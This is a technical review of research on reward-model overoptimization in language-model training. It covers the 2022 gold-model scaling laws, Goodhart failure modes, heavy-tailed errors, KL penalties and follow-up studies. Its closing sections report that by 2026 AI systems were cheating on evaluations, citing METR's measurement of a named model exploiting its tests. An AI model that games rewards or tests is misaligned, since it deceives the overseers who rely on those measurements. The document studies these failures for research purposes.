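The initial policies are GPT-3 models trained on human demonstrations from the InstructGPT project. Most runs start from a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few start from one with 6 billion.

The policy generates two answers to each prompt for the training data, and the gold model scores both. The answer with the higher score is always labelled "preferred", however small the margin. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, so that the higher-scoring answer was preferred only with the probability the gold model assigned to it, but this gave noisier results. They made 100,000 comparisons and held out 10% from training to measure the validation loss.

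The proxies learn from the other 90,000 comparisons or a subset of them. They have between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so even the largest is half the size of the gold model. The researchers also trained two smaller proxies but excluded them because they did little better than chance and did not follow the trend.

For best-of-n optimization, the researchers calculated the divergence as a function of n. They used the estimator that Nakano and colleagues had described for WebGPT, which requires at least 60,000 gold scores per prompt for a curve that extends to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO with mostly default settings and set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of runs. They caution that other settings might produce different trends.

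Finally, the gold model scores the answers of the optimized policy. The optimization itself never uses these scores.

### Putting the scores on one scale

The researchers shifted every model's scores so that the initial policy averages zero, then divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. A gold score of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the initial policy's average. They later decided that the division was unnecessary but kept it.

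The proxies needed another correction because their training labels overstate the gold model's confidence. Suppose the gold model scores two answers 0.2 apart. Under the logistic formula, the higher-scoring answer has a 55% chance of winning a comparison, but the training label records only that it won. A proxy trained on many such pairs can learn to assign a gap of 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance. It would still rank the two answers correctly, but its scores would be 15 times too far apart.

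Gao and colleagues fixed this by multiplying all of a proxy's scores by one number, chosen to give the lowest loss on a set of comparisons with "soft" labels, which record the gold model's probability instead of just the winner. In the invented case above, the number would be 0.2/3, or about 0.07. Without this step, the distance between a proxy curve and a gold curve would partly reflect how the labels were made.

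The researchers made all these corrections after the experiments. Shifting and rescaling the scores doesn't affect best-of-n, which depends only on their order. The researchers expected almost no effect on reinforcement learning either, because the Adam optimizer, which computes the weight updates, adapts to the scale of the loss.

### The two laws

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score after best-of-n sampling follows

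R(d) = d(α − βd)

and after reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and also depend on the proxy, so the researchers had to fit them to measured gold scores. Both formulas give a score of zero at d = 0 because of the recentering.

In the best-of-n law, α is the initial gain in gold score per unit of d, and the loss term βd² eventually exceeds the total gain αd. The loss term in the reinforcement learning law, βd ln d, grows more slowly. It is zero at d = 1, where the gold score is α, and negative at smaller d, so it raises the score there. Gao and colleagues associate α mainly with regressional Goodhart and β mainly with extremal Goodhart.

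The peak of each curve is the point where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is

α − 2βd

which is zero at d = α/2β. Putting this value back into the law gives the height of the peak:

(α/2β)(α − α/2) = α²/4β

For reinforcement learning, the slope is

α − β ln d − β

which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1). At this point, the bracket in the law equals α − (α − β) = β, and the height of the peak is βd.

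An appendix chart in the paper plots the predicted maximum gold scores for best-of-n. Its caption gives the formula as α/2β, which is the value of d at which the score peaks. The maximum score is α²/4β, so the caption appears to contain an error.

As an example with invented coefficients, suppose best-of-n has α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, and reinforcement learning has α = 0.45 and β = 0.15. The best-of-n peak is at d = 0.8/0.32 = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which requires an n of about 1,400. Its height is 0.64/0.64 = 1. For reinforcement learning, α/β is 3, so the peak is at d = e² ≈ 7.39, a divergence of 54.6 nats, and its height is 0.15 × 7.39 ≈ 1.11.

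| KL (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.78 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | out of reach | 1.11 (peak) |
| 100 | 10.00 | out of reach | 1.05 |
| 403 | 20.09 | out of reach | 0.00 |

The best-of-n law always returns to zero at twice the value of d at its peak, or four times the divergence there. In this example, reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so nobody could observe it. The reinforcement learning law returns to zero at e times the value of d at its peak, or about 7.4 times the divergence there.

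The position of the reinforcement learning peak is sensitive to small errors in the coefficients, because α/β appears in an exponent. In the example, overestimating β by 10% would move the predicted peak from 55 nats to 32. But a policy stopped at 32 nats would still have 97% of the maximum score, because the curve is so flat near its top.

### Predicting beyond the data

A formula with two free coefficients can fit many curves that rise and bend. Predicting scores at levels of optimization that nobody has measured yet is a harder test.

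Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and compared the results with curves fitted to the earlier range. The formula extrapolated well. This was a real test because data from the earlier range could miss a decline entirely. In the invented example, the gold score is 0.999 and still rising very slightly at n = 1,000, but the law predicts a fall to 0.93 at n = 60,000.

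The test is less demanding than the increase in n suggests. The law is a function of d, and drawing 60 times as many answers raises d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. The paper also shows the agreement only in a chart, without a numerical measure of the error.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the coefficients to the lower part of each curve and checked them against the upper part. They had already seen whole curves when they chose the formula, so the check did not test an advance prediction.

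"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also acknowledges that its reinforcement learning formula is wrong near the starting point. The formula's slope, α − β − β ln d, grows without limit as d approaches zero, which implies a gain per unit of d that no real policy can achieve. If the gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy can gain more than 1.41d. With the invented coefficients, the formula exceeds this limit only when d is below about 0.002, far from the peak at 7.39.

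The researchers tried two formulas without this defect:

- **d(α − β ln(1 + d))** has a finite slope of α at the start, but its predictions at higher divergences were substantially worse.
- **d(α − βd^γ)** also starts with a slope of α, but it needs a third coefficient, γ, and the best fits had small values of γ.

The second formula relates the two laws. With γ = 1, it is the best-of-n law. When γ is close to zero, d^γ is approximately 1 + γ ln d, so the formula becomes approximately d((α − β) − βγ ln d), which has the form of the reinforcement learning law. The methods therefore differ mainly in how fast the loss term grows with d. The paper does not derive either law from a theory of reward models. In an online summary, first author Leo Gao (posting as leogao) writes that the team suspects there are deeper theoretical reasons for the formulas.

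### Larger reward models

Stiennon and colleagues had measured how reward-model accuracy improves with size, but they had only one curve from reinforcement learning, so they could not tell how a larger reward model affects the peak. Gao and colleagues could test this because each additional curve required only computation. They held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied the proxy reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

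For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every size, so only β changed. With both methods, β fell as the proxy grew. The trends were approximately logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in parameters changed a coefficient by about the same amount.

If α stays the same and β falls, the reinforcement learning peak moves to a higher divergence. The peak also rises if it lies beyond d = 1. The table shows the effect of equal steps in β, with α fixed at 0.45. All the coefficients are invented.

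| β | Peak d | KL at the peak (nats) | Peak gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 4.48 | 20 | 0.81 |
| 0.15 | 7.39 | 55 | 1.11 |
| 0.12 | 15.64 | 245 | 1.88 |

Each equal reduction in β brings a larger gain than the last, so a steady logarithmic decline in β with model size would make large reward models far more robust than small ones. The decline can't continue forever, because β would eventually reach zero. The law would then have no peak, even though the proxy might still differ from the gold model. The experiment's reward models span a thousandfold range of sizes, and the largest is half the size of the gold model, so the results don't show where the trend would change.

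Because the coefficients varied smoothly with reward model size, the researchers could predict the peak gold score for a given size. They had less success predicting the proxy scores, which the policy is actually optimizing. For best-of-n, a plot of the proxy score against d looks almost straight but curves slightly downward, so a straight line fitted poorly. Formulas of the same form as the gold laws gave much lower values of β and underestimated the proxy score at high divergences for both methods. The proxy scores appear to grow roughly in proportion to d eventually, as Bai and colleagues had found, but with an early bend and a few outliers among the smallest models and datasets.

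### More comparisons

With a proxy of 12 million parameters, training on more comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization under both methods. For best-of-n, the researchers tested every combination of reward-model size and dataset size. But α and β did not follow a clean trend as the data grew, so the paper gives no formula for the effect of dataset size.

Proxies of all sizes learned almost nothing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Their validation losses stayed close to 0.693, the loss from guessing 50% every time, and optimizing against them barely improved the gold score. Above this threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

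One possible explanation is that a small dataset allows too few updates to the weights. The proxies trained on 64 comparisons at a time, so a single pass through 2,000 comparisons made only about 31 updates. The researchers tested this by repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times and comparing the result with a single pass through 8,000.

| Training data | Passes | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
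| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

Training the proxies further on the same data left the gold score unchanged, while training them on new data raised it substantially. The proxies were limited by the number of distinct examples in their training data.

More surprisingly, larger proxies did not pass the threshold much earlier than smaller ones. In the 2022 version of the paper, Gao and colleagues say that this result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be an artifact of the setup.

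Four years later, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) addressed the missing formula for data. It repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the paper recorded the peak gold score for best-of-n with n up to 8,192. The peak grew as a constant plus a multiple of the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and one based on ln M explained 99.0%, so those runs hardly distinguish the two. With noise-free labels, the square-root formula fitted significantly better for the larger proxies. The curve was smooth from 600 comparisons upward, which is some evidence that the threshold near 2,000 was specific to the 2022 setup.

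Researchers would like to know how robust a reward model is before optimizing against it. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whether they reached that loss through model size or data. They compared the losses with gold scores at n = 1,000 and described the result as weak evidence for the idea.

### Larger policies

The policy's size made little difference to overoptimization in the 2022 experiment, although a more capable policy might be expected to find a reward model's errors sooner. Pan and colleagues had found several environments in which larger policies did more harm under a bad proxy, sometimes abruptly.

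The researchers compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimizing each against proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy began with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both policies reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold score, which indicates how much a policy is exploiting the proxy, was also nearly the same for both.

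For the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the larger policy had a lower divergence than the smaller one, so it was not simply moving faster along the same curve. Gao and colleagues offer a tentative explanation that treats this training as Bayesian inference, with the initial policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that view, a larger policy might only model the human demonstrations better, without putting more pressure on the reward model.

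This part of the study used only two policies, one five times the size of the other. Pan and colleagues had covered a much wider range of sizes, and some of the sudden changes they found appeared only above a certain size. The 2022 comparison could easily have missed such a change.

### How the two methods use divergence

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does for the same improvement in gold score. The gold score also starts to decline at a much higher divergence under reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues had seen the same difference on a smaller scale in WebGPT.

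In best-of-n, divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the policy left by the previous step. Without a penalty, divergence grows approximately with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly doubles d and quadruples the divergence.

This is why Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by their divergence. Proxy score is a better basis for comparison. When they plotted gold score against it, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but it then peaked at a higher gold score. So a method with higher divergence can still produce the better policy.

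A reader of the online summary asked why the team had used KL divergence, since it isn't a true distance. The main reasons given were that earlier work had used it to measure reinforcement learning and that it puts a firm limit on how much the policy's output probabilities can change.

### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty prevents overoptimization by running reinforcement learning at several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each.

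A strong penalty made the divergence level off during training, but at any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty. In this setup, a designer could therefore get the same gold score by training without a penalty and stopping early.

At the same divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than policies trained without one, but no higher gold scores, so the gap between the two scores was larger. The other experiments therefore used no penalty.

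One reader of Leo Gao's summary pointed out that two policies with the same divergence and gold score but different proxy scores can't be the same policy, so the penalty leads training to a different policy that the gold model happens to rate equally. The reader added that this equivalence should no longer hold for a very large, well-trained proxy, because such a proxy would closely match the gold model, and a higher proxy score at a given divergence would then mean a higher gold score too. Gao guessed that the extra steps a penalized run takes to reach the same divergence might do something unusual, perhaps exploiting the proxy further. The team had not measured how far apart the two kinds of policy were.

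The researchers trust this finding less than the others. It rests on gold-score curves that overlap in a chart. They had seen the same behavior in other environments, but it did not appear under some training settings.

PPO's built-in limit on large updates also slows the policy's drift from its starting point. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues write that they do not know why.

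### What the gold model leaves out

The experiment's most important limitation is that, because a gold model replaces the human labels, it can't measure how those labels fail to match what people want. It measures only how the reward model fails to match the labels. In ordinary use, either failure can cause a policy to depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues illustrate the unmeasured kind with a robotic hand from earlier OpenAI research. People judged the hand from video, and it learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. Even a reward model that predicted their labels perfectly would have rewarded this behavior.

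In a reply to a reader, leogao divides the problem into three gaps. A reward model can be less valid on unfamiliar text, it can fit its training data imperfectly, and the data can misrepresent what people intended. His summary suggests that the last gap, which the setup does not capture, may account for most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective for an AI system.

Correlated errors between reward models are a particular concern because the proxies and the gold model all use the GPT-3 architecture, and the policies came from the same family of pretrained models. If the proxies share some of the gold model's mistakes, the measured β would be lower than the β for a proxy trained on human labels, and the predicted peak would come too late.

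A project with human judges can't take its α and β from the 2022 charts, because the coefficients depend on the reward model, its data and the optimization method. Fitting them requires true scores at several levels of optimization.

All the main results come from one collection of prompts and one family of models. The researchers saw similar-looking curves in the WebGPT setting but published no fits for them, and they called for tests in other environments. They also left other ways of optimizing against a reward model for later work, including beam search, which builds an answer step by step and keeps only the most promising partial versions. Their prediction for repeated rounds of labeling and training assumes that the coefficients stay the same between rounds, which they had not checked.

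## What the measured curves say about the four kinds of failure

Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients α and β to the gold scores, then interpreted them using Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of failure.

| Kind of failure | Where it should appear in the curves |
|---|---|
| Regressional | The gap between the slope of the proxy score and α |
| Extremal | Mostly β, which makes the gold score fall |
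| Causal | In the same place as regressional failure |
| Adversarial | Nowhere, because the models were too weak for it |

The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, the square root of the KL divergence. If a fixed share of that rise is noise, the linear part of the gold score should be less steep by the same share. The β term represents the effect of the policy's answers becoming unlike the reward model's training data, so that the reward model's scores stop tracking the gold scores. On this reading, the steady fall in β with reward-model size means that larger reward models score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

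The mapping leads to a prediction about training in rounds, with new labels and a new reward model for each round. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance d/k, that the distances add up, and that α and β never change. Each round of reinforcement learning then gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Splitting a run into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold score and doesn't change the α term, so new labels should reduce extremal failure but not regressional failure. With the invented coefficients used earlier (α = 0.45, β = 0.15), using four rounds to reach d = 7.39 would raise the gold score from 1.11 to 2.65. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to stop holding when the rounds become very short.

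### Does α measure noise?

In the taxonomy's normal model, if the goal has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.5, a policy can raise the proxy score by at most 1.73d. The goal rises by two thirds of that, or 1.15d, and the remaining 0.58d is the regressional loss.

This works only if the proxy scores are exaggerated. In their theoretical model, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that equals the expected gold reward given the available comparisons. Its average score matches the average gold reward under every policy, so there is no gap, even with few comparisons and a poor proxy. Gao and colleagues also rescaled their proxies to match the gold model's confidence. In the normal example, this rescaling would multiply the proxy scores by roughly two thirds and put the proxy line almost on top of the gold line. Any large gap left in Gao and colleagues' charts would then have to come from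 something other than well-behaved noise.

Another problem with the reinforcement learning law is that its logarithm depends on the unit of divergence. Measuring in bits instead of nats multiplies every d by 1.20. The curve is unchanged, but α/β goes from 3 to 3.18 in the invented example. If the proxy's slope is 0.60 in nats, the "regressional" gap is 25% of the slope in nats but 20% in bits. The amount of noise in a reward model can't depend on the choice of unit. The best-of-n law doesn't have this problem.

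A less noisy proxy should also have a higher α, since more of each unit of d contributes to the goal. Yet a single α fitted the reinforcement learning runs for proxies from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Either a thousandfold increase in size removed no noise, which would be surprising, or α in that law mostly reflects something other than noise.

### The monotonicity argument

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score to extremal failure partly because they rule out noise as the cause. They assume that the goal is normally distributed and that the noise is independent of it. If the noise is also normal, the expected goal rises in fixed proportion to the proxy, as the taxonomy's formula states. They prove that the formula also holds approximately for noise with any distribution, provided the noise stays within a small distance δ of its mean. As δ shrinks, the formula's error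 shrinks faster than the variance of the noise.

The fixed proportion is positive, so under these assumptions a higher proxy score always means a higher expected goal value, though noise can shrink the gain. The measured gold scores do fall, so either the noise violates the assumptions or another kind of failure is present. Gao and colleagues mention both possibilities and expect extremal failure to be the main cause.

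In the earlier example of a proxy that overrates one option in 1,000, the noise is bounded and independent of the goal, but not small. The average goal value keeps falling beyond the best of 1,000 and is about 0.9 for the best of 3,000. It is back up to 2.5 for the best of 100,000, because the sample then contains about a hundred overrated options, and selection among them favors those with higher goal values. An experiment that stopped at a few thousand samples would show only the rise and the fall.

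### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine errors without a bound. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Their theorem on selection by threshold has these conditions:

- The error X is independent of the goal G, and G has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible for it.
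- Very high values of G are much rarer than very high values of X. For some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ · P(G > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

In that case, as the threshold on the proxy rises, the average goal value among the options that clear it returns to the average over all options. The whole gain from selection disappears, even though the noise is independent. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

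In an invented example of this effect, the goal is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the error has one of three distributions: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with a mean of 1, or a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² (for x above 1).

| Share of options kept | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, exponential error | Average goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
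| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

A good option needs 1 point less error than a bad one to pass the threshold. With a normal error, the smaller amount is far more likely at high thresholds, so nearly all the options that pass are good. With the power law, an error above 99 is almost as rare as one above 100, so the good option's advantage vanishes. With an exponential error, the borderline case, the advantage is the same at every threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the goal levels off in the same way when it is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

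They also offer a rough rule for thick-tailed errors. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of ρ, keeping a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 would justify narrowing the options only to about the top half, and safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.

If the proxy's error is independent of the goal, selecting options above a threshold can't lower the average goal value below where it started, however heavy the error's tail, because a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear the threshold. The same is true of best-of-n. Under the 2022 laws, however, the gold score eventually falls below its starting value of zero and keeps falling. An average gold score clearly below zero after best-of-n would therefore show that the proxy's errors are related to the quality of the answers, although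 best-of-n rarely lowers the score that far.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed, and the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and gave an ambiguous result, but a policy that writes random strings is not a realistic starting point.

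Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with an optimization method designed for attacking language models. The best string they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats, while the policy's average score would rise by less than 0.03. Best-of-n would raise the average score far more at the same divergence.

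These results make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for the 2022 curves, but the evidence is indirect because the reward models were different and the measurements were of the proxy's scores, not its errors. The error could in principle be heavy-tailed even when the score is light-tailed, if the goal cancelled it, but Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual. The search could also have missed higher-scoring strings. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially.

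Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent and light-tailed and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty toward zero can make the average value of the goal as high as one likes. But they write that errors do not seem to be independent in practice, and that the result is false under the obvious ways of weakening that assumption.

### Errors that depend on quality

Dependence alone doesn't produce a peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the goal and the error be jointly normal with any covariance c. If the goal has variance a and the error variance b, with a greater than b, the average goal above a high proxy threshold m is approximately

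m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The goal keeps rising, although its correlation with the proxy among the selected options goes to zero. This is called benign Goodhart. If the error varied more than the goal and had a strong enough negative covariance with it, the goal would fall from the start. Neither case gives a rise followed by a fall.

A peak can appear once good and bad answers have different spreads. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the proxy scores of correct and incorrect answers as two normal distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy under best-of-n first rises and then falls. The highest score among n draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so the best incorrect answer catches up with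 the best correct one at about

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

This gives the approximate scale of n at which the curve turns, not the exact peak. If correct answers lead by 1 point and have a standard deviation of 1, incorrect answers with a standard deviation of 1.3 catch up at about n = 260. With a standard deviation of 1.2, they catch up at about n = 270,000, which is larger than any n in the 2022 experiment.

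Every distribution here is light-tailed, and no answer lies outside the region where the model holds. The taxonomy doesn't clearly classify this case, because selection for noise suggests regressional failure but the fall in gold score suggests extremal failure.

Heavy tails can do more damage when the error depends on the goal. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors occur mostly where the goal is low, and optimizing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster there, so tail weight alone is not a reliable measure of danger.

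### A fall without a change in the proxy

The extremal reading of β assumes that the reward model gets worse as the policy moves away from the initial policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation that does not need this assumption. It represents a policy as a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of these lists. The lists for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

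Inside the polytope, an optimizer that always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest travels straight along the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When the path hits a face, it has to continue along that face, and the true reward may start to fall.

In an invented two-dimensional version, the proxy is x + y, the goal is 2y − x, and y can't exceed 3. The angle between their gradients is about 72°. From (0, 0), the optimizer moves diagonally to (3, 3), where the proxy is 6 and the goal is 3. After that it can raise the proxy only by increasing x, which lowers the goal. By x = 7, the proxy has reached 10 and the goal has dropped to −1. The limit on y changed which improvements were available, while the formulas for the proxy and goal stayed the same.

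This resembles the circular boundary in Garrabrant's extremal example and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's resource limit. It gives β a second possible meaning. A larger reward model might have a lower β because its scores are more reliable on unfamiliar answers, or because its direction is closer to the gold model's on all answers.

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and did so less often when the angle between the proxy and true rewards was small. The explanation applies to environments with a modest number of states, but nobody can list the faces of the polytope for a language model.

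### One curve, several causes

The kinds of failure are hard to separate, as the example of answer length shows. Gao and colleagues use it to illustrate both extremal and causal failure. In the extremal version, longer answers really are better within the training data, but stop being better beyond some length. In the causal version, informative answers tend to be long, and the reward model rewards the length instead of the information. Both versions produce longer answers that are no better, and both can produce the same gold curve.

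An experiment could distinguish the extremal version from the causal version by lengthening ordinary answers without adding information. The answers would improve only in the extremal version.

By Garrabrant's test, causal failure should disappear under best-of-n, which only selects among sampled answers. If long answers tend to be informative, selecting long ones will also select informative ones. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so it can teach the policy to pad its answers. Causal failure should therefore make the gold score at a given proxy score lower under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. Gao and colleagues saw this early in training, but reinforcement learning went on to reach a higher gold score than best-of-n, and the methods differ in other ways that could explain the early gap.

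*On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, defines three causal structures, including a hidden common cause, and concludes that learning that ignores the structure can make the proxy diverge from the goal. A plot of gold score against d doesn't contain the causal information needed to tell these structures apart.

A reader of leogao's online summary objected to the mapping, seeing no reason why the effects of Goodhart's law should separate so neatly. The reply defended a clean separation only for noise that satisfies the assumptions of the monotonicity proof, and agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry". The mapping is therefore an interpretation of the coefficients, and the gold curves alone can't confirm it.

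A more direct test is to change the suspected cause and check whether the fall disappears. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds a penalty for answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model. Standard best-of-n shows the usual rise and fall as n grows, but the penalized version keeps improving. This is stronger evidence for the extremal reading than any fit of β, although the penalty could also remove rare overrated answers if they look unusual.

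### The advice to regularize

The 2022 experiment only partly supports Garrabrant's advice to regularize against extremal failure, because a KL penalty did no better on the gold score than stopping early. A KL penalty discourages useful and harmful changes to the policy equally, while *From Curiosity to Caution* specifically penalizes answers that the reward model is likely to score incorrectly.

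Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit can fail completely if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose that under the initial policy one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000, as in the power-law example. A policy that gives such an answer once in 1,000 times raises its average score by about 10 points or more, at a divergence of about 0.01 nats. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.14 points. Policies like this have a very high proxy score but barely improve the goal. Kwa and colleagues note that other policies also score highly, so whether training finds these ones depends on the details of the training.

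Using regularization also requires deciding how far is too far. Aouad and colleagues suggest an answer based on the amount of data. In their model the gold rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, the training data contains M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. No policy with a divergence of K can gain more than

σ · √( 2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)) )

The first limit is the square-root bound already given for normal scores. The second arises because the comparisons give little information about responses they don't include. With 90,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the second limit becomes the tighter of the two at 7.5 nats, and doubling the data raises that point by only about 0.7 nats. The second limit is an upper limit on the gain, so it does not predict a fall beyond that point.

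Karwowski and colleagues instead stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below a threshold that depends on the largest plausible angle between proxy and goal. In the two-dimensional example, a designer who knew the angle was 72° would stop at the wall, exactly at the peak. The rule prevented a fall in all their experiments, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as going further would lower the reward under at least one plausible goal, even though the reward under the actual goal might have kept rising.

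In a reply to another reader, leogao argues that regularization helps a lot but can't fully solve the problem, because it favors simple generalizations from the training data, and the simplest one may be consistently bad.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that a sufficiently capable optimizer causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. A sufficiently limited optimizer can still improve on existing performance with a suitable proxy, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Both results depend on the optimizer's capability, which the 2022 experiment tested with only two policy sizes.

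### Adversarial failure since 2022

Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to manipulate the proxy deliberately and warned that the scaling laws may break down once models can. By 2026, some AI systems exploited their tests often enough to make the results unreliable. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same setup.

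METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. According to R&D World, leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

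## Tests of the 2022 laws in other settings

Gao and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting follow-up work, including repeating the experiment in other environments, checking the synthetic setup against real ones, making reward models more robust, and running several rounds of labeling and training. Other groups worked on all four between 2023 and 2025, mostly with small open models. Parts of the 2022 result can hold without the others. For example, in a new setting, the true score might rise and fall without following either formula, and a larger reward model might help without β declining along a logarithmic trend.

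### Simulated labels and human labels

A gold model is a useful substitute for people only if optimizing against its labels fails in the same way as optimizing against human labels. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated and human labels directly. The Stanford researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open language model, on 10,000 demonstrations, then used it to write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers labeled the pairs, and so did a simulator that prompted commercial language models such as GPT-4. The researchers trained reward models on each set of labels and optimized against these models with PPO, best-of-n sampling and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a policy on its own best-of-n answers.

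When people both supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate against Davinci003, an OpenAI model, rose and then fell as the reward-model score increased. Stiennon and colleagues had reported a similar curve in 2020, but for summaries rather than general instructions.

Policies trained and judged with labels from the simplest simulator, a single GPT-4 prompt, did not show the fall from overoptimization. Yet the simulator agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%). Its labels also made best-of-1,024 look much better than PPO, whereas human judges gave PPO the higher win rate.

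The single GPT-4 prompt was too consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a label differed from the majority of three labels from the same source, and found a rate of 0.35 for people but only 0.10 for the prompt. They then built a pool of 13 simulated annotators, using different models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. These changes raised the rate to 0.43, and overoptimization appeared. It was strongest with both changes but also seemed to be present with random flips alone.

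Random flips don't change which answer the labels favor on average. If an annotator prefers answer B with probability P, the labels after flipping favor B with probability

0.75P + 0.25(1 − P) = 0.25 + 0.5P

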